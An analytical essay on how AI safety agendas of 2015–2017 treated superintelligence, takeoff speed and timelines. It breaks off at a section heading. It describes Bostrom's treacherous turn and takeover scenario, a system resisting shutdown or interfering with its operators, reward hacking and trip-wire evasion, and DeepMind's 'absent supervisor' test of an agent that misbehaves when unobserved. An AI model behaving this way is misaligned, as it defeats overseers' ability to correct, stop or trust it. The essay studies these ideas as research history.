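# Agnosticism about superintelligence and timelines in the AI safety agendas of 2015–2017

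## What was the dispute about AI risk in 2014 and 2015?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. Between 2015 and 2017, several prominent AI researchers published agendas for the field, in which they listed open technical problems and asked colleagues to start working on them. They took no firm position on whether or when machines would surpass human beings, but argued that the work was worth doing anyway.

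These agendas followed a loud public argument over *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. Famous people in the technology business repeated the warning, while many AI researchers thought it overblown. The ideas in dispute were much older than the book.

### Good's machine and the sceptics of 2009

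A *superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used a slightly wider definition that covers any such intellect, whether or not it runs on a computer. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, sustained growth in capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a short passage that Bostrom quotes and dates to 1965, Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design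 better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving, but much less reason to expect a large total improvement. If each generation of machines gained half as much over its predecessor as the previous generation did, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain, however many generations followed. Whether real improvements would shrink like this, hold steady or grow is an empirical question that the argument does not settle. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine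 within the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

Over the following decades, mostly futurists took up the idea. The writer Vernor Vinge built on it in a 1993 essay about a coming "singularity", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted for 2045. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

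In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, to examine such claims and the nearer social effects of AI. AAAI listed Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni among the members. After months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison with that meeting, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had progressed gracefully and at a pace its own practitioners called somewhat disappointing.

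Their interim report records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup that studied these matters wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It also agreed that more research would be valuable on ways to understand and verify what complex computational systems might do, and so minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted research on the intelligence explosion itself, beginning with a better definition, because the idea was too loosely described for anyone to estimate its likelihood.

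A group of eminent researchers did not believe in the catastrophe but still asked for safety research. That combination turned out to matter more than the scepticism did. The report is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion because Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and little of the reasoning behind the panel's doubts. They also gave no date for human-level AI, although AAAI had asked the panel to consider both the timing and the nature of AI successes.

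### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom wrote a book on what the panel had set aside. In outline, his argument has five steps.

1. **Superintelligence is possible.** Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so the thing can be done, though Bostrom concedes that this shows very little about how hard it is for engineers. Digital minds would also have advantages that brains lack. A billion copies of one program could pool their memories every hour, so that each copy knew whatever any of them had just learned.

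2. **It may arrive suddenly.** Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

   $$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance, which Bostrom adds to Good's argument, is the system's resistance to improvement. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. From then on, each gain in capability also increases optimization power, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the effect.

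3. **Its goals may be misspecified.** A *misspecified objective* is a formal goal that differs from what its designer wanted. Give a system the goal of making people smile, and the most effective method may be to paralyse their facial muscles into a grin. A superintelligent system might well represent what its designers had meant, but that would not help, because the goal they wrote down is the one that drives its choices. Bostrom adds that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.

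4. **The first such system could gain decisive power.** By a "decisive strategic advantage" Bostrom means a lead large enough for complete world domination. The lead need not be long in calendar time. Suppose the climb from human level to far beyond it takes a year, nine months to the crossover and three months after it, and that one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader finishes in month twelve. The rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen.

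5. **Nobody could correct the error.** A system with that much power could stop people from changing its goals or replacing it. Earlier tests might not expose the fault either, since a weaker system with the wrong goal can have good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Engineering normally proceeds by trial and error, and here the first serious error would end the trials.

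Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence built without great care would probably cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He hedges every step, claiming only what could or would likely happen, and writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. A reader can accept some steps and reject others. Someone who expects a slow transition to superintelligence has less reason to accept the fourth step, because Bostrom thinks such a transition would probably involve several projects advancing side by side.

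None of the five steps contains a date. Bostrom said at the outset that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict one precisely. He did report *timelines*, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In a set of surveys, researchers' median estimates gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075 that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, and he thought the respondents had given too little weight to late arrival. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from September 2014, he said "Nobody knows" when asked how long the world had before a machine became superintelligent.

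### The warnings and the irritation

The public version of the argument was less careful. Burden notes that the book won praise from Microsoft founder Bill Gates and from Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. An interview with Bostrom, headlined *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, reported that Musk had also voiced his concern on Twitter in 2014. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought the danger came with a deadline. Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre that Bostrom led.

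Rebuttals came quickly. In January 2015 *Business Insider* gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots would one day kill everyone, and *Popular Science* published "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed both Bostrom's book and the dispute in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He complained that many of the rebuttals pointed to the limits of existing AI and so missed the argument. Bostrom had granted that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but argued that making them safe is hard enough to justify starting early.

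Part of the researchers' annoyance predated the book. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that looks back on the AAAI panel, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2008–09 had come from outside AI and that people in the field had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The panel had already complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI into use. Researchers who worked on privacy or on handing control between a machine and its operator must have thought the celebrity warnings of 2014 repeated these faults before a larger audience.

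The field's history probably sharpened the reaction, though this is an inference. Inflated promises about AI had led to two "AI winters", in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when funding fell and the field's name became an embarrassment. Talk of machines about to overtake humanity sounds like hype even when it is meant as a warning. Bostrom also wrote in his book that the pioneers of AI had given "no lip service", let alone serious thought, to the safety of what they were trying to build, which may have offended researchers whom those pioneers had taught.

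AI researchers were themselves divided. Selman reported that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of them had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. More of them now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it. Selman proposed only that they agree to build safeguards into AI systems, which would involve plenty of interesting research.

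*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (hereafter *Research Priorities*), a 2015 paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, was the first of the agendas and took that approach. It presents itself as a natural continuation of efforts such as the AAAI panel. The paper accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. The letter received more than 8,000 signatures.

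### Ceiling, speed and date

In this dispute, "superintelligence" stood for several claims at once, so people often responded to a claim that nobody had made. The dispute is easier to follow as three separate questions.

The *capability ceiling* is the highest level that AI can reach, if there is one. In the *Popular Science* article, which Brundage quotes, the leading neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the complexity of the problems might grow exponentially, so that AI research would one day hit "a kind of wall", perhaps the same one that limits human intelligence. Computers might then end up about as smart as people but with faster access to much more knowledge. Bengio thought that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses, so he suspended judgement about the ceiling.

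*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A *discontinuous takeoff* is a sudden jump. He expected an explosive takeoff but did not rule out a slow one. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading of Bostrom's book, questioned the ratio in the second step because she had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more money on a technology, a rough measure of effort, strongly affects how fast it improves. Superintelligence could still be possible even if both objections were right.

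Another question was about timelines, or when human-level AI would arrive. It was the only question in the dispute on which the limits of the AI of 2015 had much direct bearing. A program's inability to hold a conversation is some evidence that human-level AI is far off, but very poor evidence about what would happen after it arrived.

The three answers are almost independent of one another. Bostrom points out that someone can be agnostic about when machines will reach human level and still strongly believe that the takeoff from there to superintelligence will be quick. His own position was similar. He was confident that machines could far surpass people, inclined to think the takeoff would be fast, and uncommitted on the date. The main exception is that if AI cannot get much past human level, the question of takeoff speed does not arise, though the date at which machines reach human level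 is still open. An author who declines to take a position on "superintelligence" may therefore be withholding judgement on how capable AI can become, how fast the takeoff would be, when machines will reach human level, or all three, and different parts of Bostrom's argument still apply in each case.

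## What did the agendas say about superintelligence and dates?

An AI safety agenda from 2015–2017 could be "agnostic" about superintelligence in four different ways. These are easy to confuse because none of them involves predicting that superintelligence is coming.

- *Suspended judgement.* The engineer considers the question and answers that nobody knows.
- *A conditional claim.* The engineer says that if the river floods, the town archive will be under water. This is no forecast about the river, but it is a claim about the archive.
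- *Scepticism.* The engineer thinks a flood is unlikely. A sceptic can still recommend a survey of the river bank.
- *Silence.* The engineer hands in a report on the town's roofs. Nobody can tell from it what the engineer thinks about the river.

The stances differ in what would count against them. A flood that spared the archive would refute the conditional claim. A run of floods would count against the sceptic's view, and the river's behaviour would be irrelevant to the report about roofs. Authors can also take one stance on the capability ceiling and another on takeoff speed or dates, as most of the authors here did.

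### Two sizes of "if"

Russell and colleagues split *Research Priorities* into short-term and long-term halves. The short-term half covers the economics of automation, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science section has four parts: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against attackers, and control once the system is running. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. An engineer can work on this problem without any view about the future of AI.

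The long-term half covers the same four parts for much more capable AI. Russell and colleagues have in mind systems that learn from experience as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. This is a weaker requirement than superintelligence, since a system only slightly better than people would meet it. They argue that if there is a "non-negligible probability" that researchers will build such systems "in the foreseeable future", then work beyond the short-term half is worth doing now.

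Russell and colleagues do not estimate the probability of superintelligence, but they reject the view that everyone can safely treat it as zero. They report that researchers' estimates vary widely but that few would confidently call the probability negligible, because eminent scientists have been badly wrong about what was impossible. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues compare safety research to home insurance, arguing that even a small probability justifies a modest investment. They give no date more specific than the "foreseeable future."

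They make some firm claims about how advanced AI would behave if it were built. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task would "rationally avoid" being switched off or repurposed, because either would stop it from finishing. They also think that very capable and general systems would be likely to try to manipulate or take over their own reward signals. Someone can accept these claims while doubting that such systems will ever exist. But the claims do take a position on how advanced AI would behave, and they come close to the third step of Bostrom's argument.

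The intelligence explosion comes up twice, first as an engineering problem. Russell and colleagues ask how anyone could verify a system that improves itself many times, and cite Good and Vinge on such systems. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. A sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that reasons within one cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy. The problem does not depend on whether anyone will build such a machine or how fast it would improve.

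The second mention, at the end of the subsection on control, lists superintelligence and the intelligence explosion as subjects for research. The paper says only that other projects had highlighted this research as potentially valuable, and then quotes two of them, the AAAI panel and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The quotation from the panel opens with its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the words that extended this scepticism to a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The omitted words were the most relevant part of the sentence for a subsection on control, and a reader who did not look up the original would think the panel had doubted only the explosion.

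The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the safety of very advanced AI, released its own machine-learning agenda in 2016. It too is conditional, with much more packed into the "if". Jessica Taylor, in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk given that year, said the aim was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks in the world. Taylor, who led the project, listed three assumptions:

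1. Future AI will probably look like more powerful versions of existing machine learning.
2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks people can, is likely to arrive relatively soon, "say, in the next couple of decades".
3. Building AGI that pursues fairly concrete tasks, such as curing cancer, is a good idea, and researchers can already make progress on how to do it.

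Taylor was not confident that all three were true. She thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention from AI researchers as the most likely alternatives, and added in a note that someone who expected AGI much later might still work on the early scenarios because they are more urgent. The "couple of decades" is therefore a planning assumption and only loosely a forecast, but it is still an explicit date. Russell and colleagues ask readers to grant only that the chance of success is not negligible.

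Taylor said that the problems in an earlier MIRI agenda, from 2014, were "agnostic" about the details of the system, meaning that they would arise for machine learning and other designs alike. Russell and colleagues cite that agenda under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". It was neutral about how someone might build a superintelligence, but not about superintelligence itself.

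### Dietterich and Horvitz, in January and October

Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI in 2015, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired its panel, published their view on superintelligence twice that year, in noticeably different words.

The January version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), was a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. Dietterich and Horvitz began with the everyday uses of AI. They mentioned that some people feared "superintelligent" systems that would threaten human survival, and remarked that new technologies naturally create new anxieties. The line that attracted attention, "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact," came later in the post.

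A long quotation on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, preserves that sentence. The thread got its current title, *(misleading title removed)*, after a commenter, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the following year, complained that the original poster had stopped quoting mid-paragraph. The next sentence began with "However" and said that a great deal of work remained on the risks of relying on AI. The poster added the missing text but insisted that Dietterich and Horvitz had written the line about science fiction, and nobody in the thread denied it. This is good evidence that the wording is genuine, because the people arguing over it were comparing the quotation with the article.

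They also disagreed about what the line meant. The poster suspected that Dietterich and Horvitz did not believe superintelligence was a real possibility. Another commenter pointed out that both men were among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and thought they were telling the public that researchers were working hard on safety and that nobody should panic.

By October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) had replaced the dismissive sentence with an argument. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, they objected that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning.

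Computational complexity is the study of how the amount of computing a problem requires grows with its size. Dietterich and Horvitz gave no calculation, but suppose, as a simple example, that planning $n$ steps ahead takes $2^n$ operations. A machine a thousand times faster can plan only about ten steps further, since $2^{10} = 1024$. If designing a better AI system is like this, each generation needs far more computing than the last for a similar gain, and the intelligence explosion peters out.

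This argument about takeoff speed has some force, but less than it seems to, because results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a system may need only approximate solutions to ordinary ones. The results are even less informative about the capability ceiling. The same limits apply to human brains, so they don't imply that machines must stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

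They also said that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even though they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to even a temporary loss of control, and matching safety practices if the risk proved significant. They thought control could be lost even without superintelligence, because a system with access to weapons or financial markets, and without careful human oversight, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

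Between January and October, Dietterich and Horvitz dropped the science-fiction line and made smaller changes in the same direction. They described three important kinds of risk in January and five in October. They had first treated the fear of out-of-control superintelligence as one more case of people giving a machine bad instructions, but in October they said this of "many" such scenarios. The two texts do not establish that they changed their minds. The forum quotation skips parts of the January article, so we can't tell from it which of the October passages were new.

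Their priorities seem to have stayed the same. In March, between the two versions, Stauth (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that Dietterich considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks more realistic dangers than machines that run amok. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) objected to comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, as if one would start once researchers had gathered enough "Smartonium" in one place. The rest of that essay's title is "And How to Prevent One", which suggests that he thought an intelligence explosion was possible.

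### Stanford's study and the year 2030

Horvitz also started the Stanford study that Russell and colleagues quoted. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to the AAAI panel and planned for successive groups of experts to assess AI and its effects on society for a century. The passage that Russell and colleagues quote lists loss of control as one of the study's subjects, along with the questions of whether superintelligences might one day act against human wishes, how that might happen, and what research would help.

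In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first group of experts (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) looked only as far as 2030. The group examined eight areas in which AI was already beginning to affect city life, including transportation, health care and employment (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*).

Stone and colleagues found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. This is scepticism about timing, so even a panel certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2100 could have agreed with both statements.

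Stone and colleagues went further in their overview, doubting that a race of superhuman robots like those in films was even possible. A critic in HuffPost took them to mean that machines that think and act for themselves will probably never exist. That is a fair reading of the remark about robots, but the report's main finding concerns only the near future. They had good grounds for an opinion about the next fourteen years of an existing technology, but their survey of eight areas of city life does little to support the much bigger claim about what is possible at all.

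### What *Concrete Problems* leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) seems the most agnostic of the agendas. It dealt with *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from an AI system's design or training. Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed that much of the public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

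This sentence is about how to hold a discussion, so readers could agree with it whether they think superintelligence is certain or impossible. Amodei and colleagues do not say whether the extreme scenarios are likely, possible or mistaken. They mention superintelligence again in a survey of related work, where they credit a "futurist community" with raising concerns about it. They contrast that community's approach with their own experiments on existing machine learning. They believe their work is likely to be "robustly useful" across many risks, "both short- and long-term". They give no date for human-level AI and no view on takeoff speed.

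"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that its five problems will become more important as AI advances, and points to three trends. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was becoming more promising. Agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. A reader in 2016 who expected AI progress to stall would have had less reason to care about the agenda.

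Amodei and colleagues also discuss more capable systems in the technical sections. One of the five problems is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. As a partial defence, they suggest deliberately leaving a weakness in the system as a trip wire, to reveal an agent that exploits it. They warn that "a sufficiently capable agent" might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. They also note that where a person supplies the reward, an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Neither warning requires superintelligence, but both concern systems far more capable than the cleaning robot they use as a running example.

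"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to suspending judgement in its conclusion, which describes small accidents as "a very concrete threat" but the risk of larger ones as "more difficult to gauge". This leaves open how bad accidents could get. It does not directly address how capable AI will become, although the two questions are related. Despite the uncertainty, the sentence about larger accidents also calls a forward-looking approach to safety "worthwhile and prudent".

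The difference from MIRI is clearest where both agendas discuss negative side effects. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. Taylor imagines a system that wants there to be a sandwich in the room. If it just makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success, and part of the remaining risk is that a person might switch it off. It could raise its chance to 99.9999% by making that less likely, so it has a reason to interfere with the people who run it. In both examples the designer left something out of the objective, but only Taylor's example, which leads towards Bostrom's conclusion, requires a system that understands that people can stop it and is able to make that less likely.

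### Advanced AI without a date

Two documents from 2017 put advanced AI back on the page and still gave no date for it.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published a list of 23 principles for AI. Under the principle called "Capability Caution", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what future AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. This is the clearest case in these documents of suspended judgement about the capability ceiling. Strictly, the principle applies to assuming that there is no limit as well as to assuming a low one. In practice it matters more for people who assume a low limit, because they are the ones who might decide that no preparation is necessary.

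The neighbouring principles are conditional. One calls for strict control of any system designed to improve itself in a way that could make it better quickly, and another says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Neither predicts that anyone will build such systems, though people rarely write rules for machines they think are impossible. The principles also give no dates for these developments.

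In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built a set of test environments no larger than ten squares by ten. In contrast to the approach in *Concrete Problems*, they openly chose their problems with "very powerful artificial agents (such as artificial general intelligence) in mind". They added that these long-term challenges "might not be as relevant before we build powerful *general* AI systems".

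Leike and colleagues' "absent supervisor" environment shows how they moved between the two. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A shortcut to the goal crosses a marked square. A supervisor is present in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and the agent can always tell whether it is there. Stepping on the square carries a 30-point penalty, but only when the supervisor is present. If the shortcut saves, say, four steps, an agent that maximizes points will take it only when the supervisor is absent. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long way every time, so they scored it on a hidden measure that always counted the penalty.

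Leike and colleagues compared this problem to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. The toy version shows the same behaviour but needs none of the planning or strength that makes Bostrom's version frightening. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time on all their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward. They said this was to be expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

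A *capability-neutral argument* is an argument that a problem deserves work however capable AI becomes. Amodei and colleagues came close to making one when they called their work robustly useful. Leike and colleagues did not, because they conceded that their problems might matter less until someone builds powerful general AI. They did not say when that would happen or how quickly AI might advance beyond that point.

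### Where "agnostic" is the wrong word

The table sets out the positions side by side. "None" means that the authors take no position.

| Document | Capability ceiling | Takeoff speed | Date | Main stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities*, 2015 (Russell and colleagues) | AI may surpass people at most cognitive tasks | A subject for research | "Foreseeable future" | Conditional claim |
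| *Communications of the ACM* article, October 2015 (Dietterich and Horvitz) | None | Explosion doubtful, jumps possible | Any loss of control is "far in the future" | Scepticism |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 (Amodei and colleagues) | None, but AI will keep advancing | None | None | Silence |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda, 2016 (Taylor) | Assumes smarter-than-human AI | None | Assumes AGI within a couple of decades | Conditional claim |
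| Stanford's first report, 2016 (Stone and colleagues) | Doubts superhuman robots | None | No imminent threat | Scepticism |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Avoid strong assumptions | Strict controls on self-improving systems | None | Suspended judgement |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 (Leike and colleagues) | Problems chosen with AGI in mind | None | None | Conditional claim |

Dietterich and Horvitz published sceptical views about superintelligence, as did Stone and colleagues, so "agnostic" is plainly the wrong word for them. Their support for safety research doesn't imply that they were undecided, because sceptics can support it too, as the AAAI panel did in 2009.

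"Agnostic" is misleading in a different way for *Research Priorities* and the Asilomar principles, because they are not strictly neutral about whether advanced AI is coming. Russell and colleagues argue at some length that nobody should dismiss the chance of it, but they don't discuss the opposite error of being too sure. This was reasonable given their audience, since many AI researchers in 2015 leaned towards dismissal, though a convinced sceptic would have had to give up some certainty to accept their case.

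Taylor et al. and Leike et al. were uncertain about advanced AI, but the prospect of it was why they chose their research problems. Calling them agnostic would hide the assumption behind those choices.

*Concrete Problems* is agnostic about superintelligence in the sense that it takes no side. The text does not show that Amodei and colleagues had weighed the question and could not decide. They wrote that they did not need the extreme scenarios. They could have written this whether they believed in those scenarios, doubted them, or preferred not to argue about them in print.

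## Why did the authors keep superintelligence out of the argument?

*Concrete Problems* leaves out superintelligence on purpose. In the introduction, Amodei and his five co-authors wrote that invoking extreme scenarios "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Amodei and Olah gave further reasons over the following year, and Steinhardt had discussed a similar choice in January 2014, before Bostrom's book came out.

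Researchers can have three quite different motives for keeping a disputed claim out of an argument:

- *Epistemic.* Nobody can assess the claim, so it is a poor foundation for anything else.
- *Methodological.* Research needs experiments, and nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist.
- *Strategic.* The audience dislikes the claim and would stop listening.

One person can have all three motives, but they lead to different behaviour. An author with a purely epistemic motive would avoid relying on superintelligence even among people who believed in it. One with a purely strategic motive would bring it up as soon as the audience was friendly. One with a purely methodological motive would run experiments on existing systems, but could still say in the introduction that superintelligence was the reason for them.

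### Bostrom's critics

Amodei and colleagues cite two critics of Bostrom's book, Neil Lawrence and Ernest Davis, to support their complaint about precision. Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, had published a discussion of the book in 2016. Amodei and colleagues do not say which of Bostrom's arguments either critic found imprecise.

Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, written in October 2014 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the next year. He praised the opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but thought most of the rest had serious flaws.

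One of Davis's objections was that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Bostrom's equations depend on such a quantity, and Davis thought the case for a fast takeoff was much weaker without it. Engineers can measure a computer's speed and memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence, and there isn't even a useful way to compare the intelligence of different animals. Davis added that a slow machine can do anything a machine ten times faster can do, in ten times the time.

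Davis also doubted that much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. He thought Bostrom had treated it as practically omnipotent, able to outwit eight billion people who did not want to be enslaved.

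Davis's last objection was that Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine ethics. Bostrom wondered how programmers could define moral terms using machine operations and memory addresses. Davis pointed out that the same worry applies to computer vision, which Bostrom assumed somebody would solve. He argued that an AI that was good at manipulating people would need to understand their morality anyway. Its programmers could then pick a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people would have to be dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their opinions.

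In its February 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI objected that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite, and he offered his equations only as illustrations. MIRI also argued that saving time could matter a great deal. A group of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, although they might still have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. On ethics, MIRI agreed with Bostrom that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it.

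MIRI made the stronger arguments about speed and ethics. Davis's proposal about admirable dead people assumes that programmers can get the machine to obey the instruction, which is much of what Bostrom thought was difficult. On measurement, though, MIRI's reply partly supports Davis. After setting aside the idea of a single quantity, MIRI had to ask several separate questions, such as whether improvements in an AI's programming ability would speed up or keep stalling, and whether they would spread to its other abilities. MIRI thought the answers favoured Bostrom, but neither side had the data to settle these questions.

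Davis's review therefore supports only part of what Amodei and colleagues cite it for. He did note that Bostrom gave neither a date nor a probability, and his point about measurement is a complaint about precision, but most of the review argues that Bostrom was wrong. Davis also didn't recommend leaving the extreme scenarios out of the discussion. He called general AI "potentially dangerous" and proposed off switches that a robot could not reach. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he didn't think they would affect anyone's research in the foreseeable future.

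### What Amodei thought nobody knew

Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in June 2016, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), and complained there that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". This repeats the epistemic reason given in the paper and adds little to it.

Amodei explained his own uncertainty in much more detail a year later, when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Amodei preferred to talk about AGI because nobody knew whether a machine would "rocket past human level or not". He said that if someone built an AGI tomorrow and made a hundred thousand copies, the copies might scan everyone's brain into software and extend human life indefinitely within days, or they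 might just be "more humans to talk to".

Amodei had worked in biophysics, and he saw reasons to expect either fast or slow progress. Scientists had already made many of the easier discoveries. Biological problems might become exponentially harder, and an experiment on living tissue can go no faster than the tissue reacts. But machines might find ways to run experiments much more quickly. He guessed that things would probably move pretty fast, but he doubted that anyone really knew.

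Wiblin was asking about superhuman AI for listeners interested in AI risk, so Amodei had little reason to play down superintelligence for their sake. He still declined to say how far a machine would surpass people, which is good evidence that the epistemic motive was sincere.

But Amodei did tell Wiblin other things that *Concrete Problems* leaves out. He thought that AGI would "definitely" be built eventually, and he saw no reason in principle why it could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the likely or default result, and he thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. But he wanted researchers to take the danger seriously as at least a small risk. He was uncertain about the capability ceiling and takeoff speed, and much less uncertain about whether human-level AI was possible.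 Uncertainty therefore explains why the paper makes no forecast about superintelligence, but it does much less to explain why the paper does not mention that its lead author expected AGI.

Similarly, Dario Amodei didn't have a date for AGI but considered safety work more important the sooner it might arrive, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that July. If AGI needed only more computing power and extensions of existing methods, research on specifying goals would have less time to catch up with research on making systems capable.

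### Research needs something to test

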